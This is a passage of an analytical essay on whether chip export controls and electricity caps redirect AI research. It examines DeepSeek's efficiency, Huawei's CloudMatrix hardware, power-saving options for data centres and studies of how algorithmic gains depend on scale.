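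Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a change across the whole field. They collected AI papers that researchers posted online between 2022 and the end of 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts for six topics: model compression, cheaper ways to adapt a finished model, faster inference, cheaper training, lower memory use, and models for phones and other small devices. For each topic in each quarter *q*, they calculated

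change = (China_q − US_q) − (China_2022Q3 − US_2022Q3)

Jin and colleagues report that China's relative emphasis on compression, inference, more efficient adaptation and small devices increased after the chip controls. A positive result means that China's count had risen by more than the American count since the third quarter of 2022, the last quarter before the controls.

The formula uses the number of papers, not their share of all AI research, so it can also be positive if China's total output grows faster than America's. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, and 10 per cent of them concern efficiency. If China's output grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,200, the measure rises by 80 papers although neither country has changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues show that China's AI research did grow much faster than America's in this period. They also count each author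 of a paper separately, so larger Chinese teams would push the measure up further.

The data also begin only two quarters before the baseline, too short a period to show whether Chinese researchers were already moving towards efficiency. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and language models became a far more popular subject everywhere. Subtracting the American count removes this effect only if researchers in both countries responded similarly. A stronger test would compare each topic's share of research over several earlier years. It would also include countries that had few advanced chips but faced no controls, to separate the effect of the controls from that of having little computing power.

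Jin and colleagues also studied how often developers copied, or forked, software repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Forking is usually the first step in adapting somebody else's software. They compared the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks. They also compared these repositories with others unrelated to language models, and found the largest differences around the export controls.

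This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general rise in interest would show up among American developers too. But the study infers a developer's country from the time of day, counting activity up to about 5 p.m. on GitHub's clock as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub records times in universal time, so the Chinese group probably includes much of the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rules, and developers might have rushed to copy its code even without the rules. Forking a repository shows interest in open software, but a developer who does so may never do research on efficiency.

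The study is mainly about openness, and its evidence on that subject is stronger. Chinese companies released many more models for anyone to download after 2022, including more than 100 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Researchers in both countries mention Chinese models at similar rates, though American patents hardly mention them. In a set of 1,981 Chinese and American open models, the best versions adapted by outside developers often matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. This helps a lab with few chips because other people use their own computing power to improve its models.

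Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to American technology made open models more valuable to China. However, the Chinese government had been promoting open collaboration since 2015, so the controls may have strengthened an existing policy. The study shows a change in Chinese AI that the controls could explain, but it does not establish that they caused it.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the ordinary trend

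Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve, and that export controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. He estimated that ordinary progress cuts costs by a factor of four each year. V3 was also worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by a margin he equated to a factor of two in cost. On that trend, a model of V3's quality would have cost about an eighth as much as those older models.

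Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper. Halving this to allow for V3's lower quality gives a gain of 1.8× to 4.5× in a little under a year. The estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress range from 1.7× to 10× a year, so V3 could have been ahead of the trend or behind it. Amodei leads a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigned for tighter controls, but the calculation takes DeepSeek's reported cost at face value, and he credits the company with real engineering advances.

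The controls may have had an effect even though DeepSeek was on trend, because it might have done worse without them. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best labs to get the same result. He said that weaker model design and training and less efficient use of data contributed equally to the gap. If he was right, DeepSeek caught up quickly. But followers usually improve faster than leaders, and a talented team might have caught up just as quickly with more chips.

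### Whether the controls were binding

The chip controls could have changed DeepSeek's research only if they limited the computing power it could get. RAND notes that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, and it bought its H800s while they were still legal. The Foundation for American Innovation dates the full effect of the controls to October 2023, about a year before DeepSeek trained V3. Much of the work behind V3 was done before that date or soon after it. DeepSeek had already used its compressed attention memory and mixture-of-experts design in V2, released in May 2024.

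Amodei thought DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. More recent figures suggest its chip supply was much more limited. According to minutes of a mid-2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Zhang reports the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The two counts are hard to reconcile, even if many of the 50,000 were slow H20s.

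The chip controls were probably constraining DeepSeek by 2024, even though it owned thousands of chips. Liang complained about the bans five months before V3, and Zhao and colleagues blamed regulation for the size of their cluster. However, DeepSeek's stockpile made the controls less restrictive than the rules alone would suggest.

Lack of money could have had the same effect as lack of chips. Chan attributes Chinese labs' limited computing to scarce capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Liang denied in 2024 that money was a problem, but the 2026 minutes mention both China's lower investment and the chip restrictions. DeepSeek had just raised $7.4 billion, and Liang reportedly said that spending all of it on computing would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American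 ones. A lab in that position would have had good reason to save computing power even without export controls.

### Methods from labs with plenty of chips

Many of the ideas in DeepSeek's models came from companies that faced no restrictions. Google researchers built mixture-of-experts language models years before DeepSeek existed, and in 2019 proposed an early way to shrink attention memory. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3, though V3 was the first large open model to use it. Researchers at Meta proposed training a model to predict several tokens at once, a method that lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. Muon, which both Moonshot and DeepSeek now use, was also developed outside China.

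Labs with plenty of chips therefore also invent ways to save computing, as one would expect, since a better algorithm is valuable to any lab. Scarcity may have had more influence on which ideas the Chinese labs adopted and how far they took them. Amodei credits DeepSeek with taking mixture-of-experts models further than anyone had before.

Chinese labs have also reduced their costs by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chan cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, but thinks it explains only part of their progress, because they have also published real innovations.

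### Would poor start-ups lead?

RAND's Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that if less computing power produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead in AI. Instead, the leaders are companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. American labs also work within fixed budgets and have made small, cheap models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lin and Heim think scarcity may encourage efficiency research, but it also limits the experiments a lab can run to discover new methods and the scale at which it can use them.

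The comparison with start-ups is good evidence against the claim that scarcity makes a lab better overall, but weaker evidence against the claim that scarcity changes what a lab works on. A typical start-up lacks money and experienced researchers as well as chips, so its failure to lead does not show the effect of a chip shortage alone. DeepSeek had an unusually strong team, a rich owner and thousands of chips. A moderate shortage might encourage such a lab to work harder on efficiency, while a severe one would leave it unable to test its ideas.

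The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90 per cent of their computing power. That is surely true, but a lab can be worse off overall and still make faster progress on efficiency.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American labs vary, but nobody in this debate claims that efficiency has closed it. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by about three to six months on standard reasoning tests. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind American companies overall and aimed to narrow the gap to three to six months. Chan estimated that China's best models in April 2026 trailed by several months or more.

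Some Chinese researchers are more pessimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned in January that the gap might be widening. His reason was that people compare Chinese models with open American ones, while most American models are closed. Lin Junyang put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

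The minutes also contain the most striking claim for DeepSeek's efficiency, that it got comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power. Because DeepSeek's models come out later than the models they match, part of that reduction is progress the whole field made in the meantime. If the field's efficiency improves 3× a year, a twentyfold reduction would take 33 months, so a lab that achieved it with a 12-to-18-month delay would be unusually efficient. At 10× a year it would take 16 months, and DeepSeek would be about average. At the 16× to 60× a year that Scher estimated for catch-up progress, it would take 9 to 13 months, though Chinese models may be part of the reason those estimates are so high.

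If DeepSeek's one-twentieth figure compares its computing power with what American labs have now, the figure overstates the saving, because those labs had much less when they built the models that DeepSeek has since matched.

The gap shows that Chinese labs' efficiency gains have not made up for their missing computing power. Liang reportedly told investors that differences in computing resources account for all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications. The gap does not measure how much the controls hurt Chinese labs, since they would probably have had less money and fewer chips than American ones anyway.

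Some of the effort that the controls redirected has gone into using other chips rather than into efficiency. DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips, and it uses a programming language called TileLang to depend less on Nvidia's software. According to the minutes, this reduces performance by only 1 to 2 per cent. The work resembles that of the British inventors who adapted their machines to Indian cotton. It gives Chinese labs access to more chips, but a lab that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little need for it.

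Chinese labs may also have less freedom to look for new methods. Lin said American companies put a huge amount of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba uses most of its own to deliver what it has already promised. Yao thinks Chinese teams can quickly reproduce and improve a method with very few chips once somebody has shown it works. Yao is less sure they can be the first to find the next one, and attributes this partly to a business culture that discourages risky research.

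## What a lab short of power, not chips, would try to save

Chinese companies have built both hardware and models around the shortage of advanced chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one machine. It competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The speeds and chip counts below come from Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) and TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. The power figures come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, by Shilov.

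| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3× |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7× |
| Operations per second per chip | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3× |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9× |
| Operations per joule | 0.54 × 10¹² | 1.24 × 10¹² | 0.43× |

Huawei makes up for slow chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity. Patel and colleagues estimate that its machine draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's. The machine fills 16 racks, four of them with network switches, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers to connect its chips. Nvidia designed a similar machine with 256 chips in 2022 but never produced it, because the optical links made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei could accept the extra power use because since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to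 that of the whole American grid.

A lab under a power cap would want Nvidia racks rather than CloudMatrix systems. With 100 MW for computing equipment, it could run 124 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on Nvidia racks, but only 54 × 10¹⁸ on CloudMatrix systems.

The Chinese evidence therefore applies to only part of what a power-capped lab would do. DeepSeek's model designs save operations, which helps a lab short of chips or power. But in hardware, the chip shortage led Huawei's engineers to use more electricity per operation. Plentiful electricity has not made up for the missing chips either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

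### Replacing old chips early

A company with plenty of power keeps an old chip running as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. If the company's power is capped, the old chip uses electricity that could run a better one, so the company has a reason to replace it sooner.

In an example from S&P Global (2026), a training cluster of 8,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) draws 15 MW. About 2,000 chips from the next generation, Blackwell, can do the same work on 4 MW. At the typical $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, the new chips would cost about $120 million. They would save 11 MW, or $5.8 million of electricity a year at $60 per MWh, and would take 21 years to pay for themselves. At the shadow prices estimated earlier, the freed power is worth between $22 million and $970 million a year, so the chips would pay for themselves in about five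 years at the lowest price and in under four months at the middle one.

The gains are larger for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks. AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt. It allows the software shortcuts companies use in practice, but checks that they do not reduce accuracy. Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 system on DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, against 2,600 for the older H200, a 24-fold gain. On another benchmark with the same model, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a gain of up to 15-fold over Hopper.

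These gains far exceed the 30 to 40 per cent annual improvement in chips' operations per joule. Nvidia attributes them to software and to linking more chips together, which helps with a model as large as V4-Pro, so a lab running small models should gain less.

A lab can replace its chips early without doing any research, if it has the money and can get new ones. It may also need a new building. Older data centres supplied 5 to 15 kW to each rack, according to S&P Global, while a full rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips draws 350 to 600 kW.

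### Running more chips at lower speed

A chip's power rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Higher speeds need higher voltage, roughly in proportion, so *GreenLLM* (2025) approximates power as the cube of clock speed. If a lab halves the power of each chip, the clock falls only to (1/2)^(1/3), or 79 per cent of full speed. The same electricity can then run twice as many chips, and total output is

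2 × (1/2)^(1/3) = 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

The lab gets 59 per cent more computing from the same megawatts. It has replaced power with chips and invented nothing.

The real gain is smaller because some power does not fall with clock speed. A chip leaks current even when it does no work, and its memory usually stays at full speed. Each extra chip also needs its share of a server, with ordinary processors and network equipment. Let *s* be the share of power at full speed that stays fixed, and *f* the clock speed as a fraction of full speed. Each chip then uses

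power = s + (1 − s)f³

The table shows what happens if the lab doubles its chips and keeps total power constant. The last column gives the elasticity of substitution between chips and electricity, which at full speed is 1 − 1.5s.

| Fixed share of power | Clock speed | Output with twice the chips | Elasticity of substitution at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 1.59× | 1 |
| 20% | 72% | 1.44× | 0.7 |
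| 30% | 66% | 1.32× | 0.55 |
| 40% | 55% | 1.10× | 0.4 |

If chips drew no fixed power, meaning power they use at any speed, the elasticity of substitution between chips and electricity would be exactly 1, too high for a power cap to favour research on saving electricity. Fixed power brings the elasticity below 1, which supports the earlier assumption of about 0.5. Once fixed power exceeds 43 per cent of a chip's total, doubling the number of chips under the same cap reduces output.

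Servers may be close to that point. Epoch AI's overhead figures for Nvidia's GB200 systems imply that the AI chips draw 57 per cent of the power that reaches the computing equipment. If the other 43 per cent stayed fixed, running twice as many servers on the same total power, with slower chips, would produce only about 1 per cent more output. In practice, slowing the chips also reduces some of that 43 per cent, but part of the chips' own power draw stays fixed.

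Slowing a chip's clock also reduces output only slightly during text generation, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, includes a test of an older Meta model, LLaMA-65B. Limiting each chip's power cut the energy for inference by 22 to 24 per cent and performance by 5 to 8 per cent. At those rates, the same chip power could run about 39 per cent more chips and produce 30 per cent more text, compared with the 25 per cent more text that the cube rule predicts. The gain shrinks to about 11 per cent if the rest of each server draws as much power as in a GB200 system and keeps drawing it when the chips slow down.

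A lab can also slow its chips too much. When *GreenLLM* tested a small language model on Nvidia's A100 chips, energy use fell as the clock slowed, then rose as it slowed further. Below a certain speed, each piece of work takes so long that the power a chip draws at any clock speed adds up to more energy than the slower clock saves.

Limiting a chip's power doesn't always save power, either. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) points out that a limit has no effect on a chip that already draws less than the limit. Setting the chip's clock speed directly avoids this problem. Large cloud companies use power limits for a different purpose, to install more chips than a site could power if every chip drew its maximum at once. The limits slow the chips down during rare peaks.

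Most of this requires only changing settings and spending money on chips, but finer control takes some engineering. By default, chips run as fast as their power and temperature limits allow, according to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026). Engineers can often save power without losing speed by slowing the processor during steps that wait for memory, and the memory during steps that wait for the processor. They still find the right settings mainly by trial and error.

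### Lower precision, better cooling and less idle time

Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry to process and less energy to move. A GB200 rack performs 180 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 720 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. These are peak ratings, so the gain in practice is less than fourfold. A lab can buy chips that support 4-bit arithmetic, but it needs research to keep models accurate at that precision.

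Cooling and electrical conversion offer smaller savings. Liquid removes heat better than air and needs less fan power, and warm-water systems can often run without refrigeration. Distributing direct current at up to 800 volts avoids several conversions that each lose energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's data centres use 9 per cent more energy than the equipment inside them. A site that cut its overhead from 14 per cent to Google's level could run about 5 per cent more equipment on the same power, and one that started at 40 per cent, as in the earlier 100 MW example, could run 28 per cent more. Most of this technology is already on sale, so the lab needs money and builders to install it.

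Failures waste power because a large training run uses thousands of chips that depend on one another. When one fails, engineers usually restart the run from its last saved state, and every chip repeats the work done since then. Nvidia claims that failures and restarts take 10 per cent of a data centre's power and that as little as 60 per cent goes to actual AI work (Cawley 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed for actual AI work*). On the 10 per cent figure, eliminating failures would yield 11 per cent more work. Nvidia sells products meant to reduce such waste, so its numbers warrant caution.

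Companies also keep spare machines running for sudden demand. Idle machines accounted for 10 per cent of the energy used for a typical prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. Google reduces this idle energy use by moving models between machines as demand changes, which is a job for software engineers more than for model researchers.

### Larger batches and smaller models

To generate each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. One read can serve many customers at once, so larger batches need less energy per reply. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that chips produce the most text in total when serving many customers at once. Each customer may then wait longer. The AA-AgentPerf test sets speed targets from 30 to 300 tokens a second, and a system that has to meet only the lowest target can fit more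 agents into each batch.

The gain from batching is hard to isolate. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks that put Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at roughly 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Benchmarks differ in batch size but also in which equipment they count, so batching explains only some of the sixfold gap. Google's own data suggest a smaller gain. In the most efficient tenth of its data centres, which use their chips more fully, a typical prompt took 0.10 watt-hours of chip energy, compared with 0.14 across all of them. Any lab can use larger batches if its customers accept slower replies, but doing so without slowing replies requires better software or a smaller model.

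Smaller models and sparse ones, such as mixtures of experts, perform fewer operations per token and read less from memory. Google distils its smaller Flash models from larger ones, and their speed also lets it use larger batches without making customers wait. Model improvements cut the energy of a typical Gemini prompt 23-fold in a year, by far the largest measured saving among these options. Such improvements also depend most on research, because researchers have to find out how to make a model smaller without making it much worse.

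### Which savings are specific to a power shortage

The table compares the options by whether they also save chips.

| Option | More work from the same power | Chips needed for the same work | What the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old chips early | 3.75× in the training example, 15× to 24× for agents | Fewer, but the lab discards working chips | Money and new chips |
| Lower clock speeds | 1.3× counting chips alone, 1.1× counting servers | More | Money and new chips |
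| Change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | Up to 4× | Fewer | New chips and research |
| Cut cooling and conversion losses | 1.05× to 1.28× | The same | Money |
| Eliminate failures | Up to 1.1× | Fewer | Engineering |
| Use larger batches | 1.4× at Google's best sites, with other causes included | Fewer | Engineering or slower replies |
| Use smaller or sparser models | 23× at Google in one year | Fewer | Research |

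A power cap makes it attractive for a lab to slow its chips, discard working ones or spend heavily on cooling, which a lab with plenty of power would have little reason to do. None of these measures requires much research by the lab. The options that do require research also save chips, so a lab short of chips or money would pursue them too.

This weakens the argument that a power cap redirects model research. The lab would probably first buy newer chips and better cooling, and run its equipment differently. Like on-site generators, these measures reduce the benefit of research. A lab has more reason to do that research once it has used up the quick savings, or if it cannot buy more chips.

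### Whether research has already moved

If the electricity shortage were already redirecting research, power efficiency should be improving faster than before. Chip makers certainly advertise efficiency more. S&P Global reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin will deliver ten times the performance per watt of Blackwell. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, has raised its goal from a 1,000-fold gain in performance per watt to a 10,000-fold gain by 2040. If the company counts from 2018, when it set the original goal, the new one requires about 52 per cent a year. That is faster than the recent trend, but it is a target, and the company set its original goal years before AI labs ran short of grid connections.

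Performance per dollar has improved faster than performance per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips have delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, compared with 30 to 40 per cent more operations per joule. Nvidia reports the opposite pattern for Blackwell, with gains over Hopper of up to 50-fold per watt and 35-fold per dollar. But the company chose these best cases, so they are weaker evidence of a general shift towards saving power.

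Google's study is the best record of energy savings at a major AI company. Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity used by the machines that serve Gemini, including idle machines and cooling. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, a 33-fold drop from a year earlier. Better models cut the energy per prompt by a factor of 23, and fuller use of the machines cut it by a further factor of 1.4. Together, these account for almost all of the drop.

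The 33-fold figure probably overstates how much more efficient the whole service became. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that handles the median prompt. Suppose 60 per cent of prompts go to a model that uses 1 watt-hour and 40 per cent to one that uses 0.1. If a fifth of all prompts then move to the smaller model, the median falls by 90 per cent, but total energy falls by only 28 per cent. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the mean, but the electricity those prompts use is still part of the total.

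The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024, more than any estimate Elsworth and colleagues list for other chatbots. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing an unusually wasteful service.

Epoch AI found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Chips could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agentic work per unit of raw capacity as a year earlier, which suggests a change in what they do well. The index behind this result, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

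This suggests that chip makers have improved the parts of their systems that long tasks depend on most. But the comparison is with raw computing capacity, not electricity, so a chip with faster memory could raise the index while using more power. Growing demand for AI agents would give chip makers reason to make the same improvements even if electricity were unlimited.

### Cost and chip shortages as rival explanations

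Google cut machine time per prompt by about the same factor as electricity, so its savings don't show that power was its main concern. In its study, the emissions from making and maintaining the hardware, which Google allocates by machine time, fell 36-fold per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues attribute this to fewer machine-hours. A company concerned mainly with cost or a shortage of chips would have wanted the same result, since hardware costs far more than the electricity it uses.

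Chips are also in short supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI modelled how much text the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could process if they ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. It concluded that demand could soon outgrow supply, particularly for agents that work with long texts, and that this may lead AI companies to put more effort into serving models efficiently. Scarcity would then be redirecting research, but it would be a scarcity of computing capacity as a whole, not of electricity alone.

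Only choices that save electricity but require more chips would show that a lab is responding to a shortage of power in particular. The cloud companies that install more chips than they can run at full power are a mild example. Labs slowing their chips all year, or scrapping Hoppers that still work, would be stronger evidence. OpenAI has so far relied mainly on getting more electricity. It tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year, no more than the ordinary trend in chips.

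## Whether a power cap would also slow the research it calls for

AI researchers test most new ideas by training models, and these tests draw on the same electricity supply as final training runs and running models for customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. A power cap therefore makes efficiency research harder to do as well as more valuable.

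Acemoglu's condition for scarcity to encourage innovation assumes that a shortage does not change the cost of research. Suppose a project costs $30 million in salaries, uses 10 MW of computing capacity for a year, and saves 20 MW for a year. If capacity costs $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, the project costs $115 million and saves $170 million, or $1.48 for each dollar spent. If a cap raises the value of capacity to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, the saving is worth $1 billion. But the capacity used for experiments is then worth $500 million, which raises the project's total cost to $530 million, so the return rises only to $1.89 per dollar.

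If the project had spent the whole $115 million on salaries, its return under the cap would be $8.70 per dollar. A cap therefore gives the biggest boost to research that depends more on people than on large experiments. How much useful research fits that description is an empirical question.

### What past innovations required

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett examined the paper that introduced it and estimated how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

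Many of the innovations took very little computing. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the models in their paper, less than a millionth of what a leading training run uses today. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

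Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

These caps are far tighter than any electricity limit a leading lab is likely to face. Eight H100s need about 14 kW, using the overheads from the earlier 100 MW example. The number of operations an innovation requires is growing 2.5× a year (95 per cent interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the hardware requirement is growing 2.1× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations (the operations figure excludes innovations that take almost none). The 100 MW site could power more than 50 clusters of that size at once, and the whole site could perform 10²⁴ operations in half a day.

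However, Barnett's figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas, early trials and later tests of whether an innovation still helps in a large model. They also leave out post-training and anything that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. A lab that tests hundreds of ideas to find one good one needs much more computing than the published experiments used.

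The growth in requirements is also hard to interpret. Researchers may run bigger experiments simply because they have bigger clusters. Barnett expects them to run smaller ones under a cap and stop unpromising ones sooner. But if innovations do need 2.5 times as many operations each year, a lab with fixed power and chips that improve by 40 per cent a year could run only about a sixth as many such experiments after three years.

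Barnett also counts every innovation equally. Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations mattered most. They used a measure called compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computing needed to match an old one. Earlier studies treated this factor as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of scale, *f(C)*:

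new method with C / f(C) operations = old method with C operations

If *f* is 2 at every scale, the new method halves the computing needed for any model. If *f* rises with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent, and a lab benefits more from the method as its training runs grow.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this figure, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. All the innovations they tested, including the Transformer, together gave a gain of 7.9×. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped. Innovations they assessed only from other papers added less than another 10×. They could therefore explain less than 100× of the 22,000× at small scale.

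They found a likely explanation when they trained models of different sizes and compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, a better result that takes a larger training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for training runs in 2023.

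| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| The 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other innovations in the reconstruction | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and better data might explain the gap.

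The 352× figure is an extrapolation from very small models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result a lot, and engineers might have narrowed the gap if they had spent years tuning large LSTMs. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models and reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since.

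If the finding holds, a lab under a power cap would lose a source of progress that needs no new ideas. As a lab's training runs grew, so did the Transformer's advantage over older designs. In the reconstruction, efficiency rose about 2.1× a year for labs at the frontier, but only about 1.3× a year for someone who kept training with 10¹⁶ operations.

A capped lab would probably do better than 1.3×, because it could still do very large training runs and benefit fully from new designs that work well at that size. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing, including those caused by energy shortages, could make such designs harder to find as well as less useful. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale shows little benefit in small tests.

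### Testing small and large models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. It estimates from published results that the Transformer gave a gain of 20× to 50× and mixture-of-experts models 7× to 11×, and it classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations gave smaller gains. Rotary embeddings, which represent word order, gave about 1.7×, as did layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range.

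They also ran their own tests on two versions of a small GPT-2-style model. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Their classification | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
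| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention, which lets each token refer to only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute needed to train the smaller model but made little difference for the larger one. A lab that tested only small models would have dropped the idea, even though it is one of the main ways to process very long texts with less compute.

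The table also gives reason to doubt the label "compute-independent", because the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, these improvements would help little in a frontier model. But two similar sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000.

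The classification of mixture-of-experts models is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant 2× for them. The 11× estimate comes from comparing the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many ways besides the use of mixture-of-experts.

### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of scale dependence. Let *A* be the quality of a lab's algorithms, *T* its training compute and *C* the capability of its models:

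C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, so capability is 5,000. Raising *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising it further to 200 adds nothing, because the lab does not have enough computing to use the better algorithms. If *T* then also rises to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this case, efficiency research under a power cap would increase capability for a while, but further research would then have no effect.

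The formula illustrates a possibility and is not an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that cause and effect may run the other way. Labs may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. If they faced a lasting limit, they might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do.

But a lab that expects new generators in two years has good reason to keep working on methods for the larger runs they will make possible.

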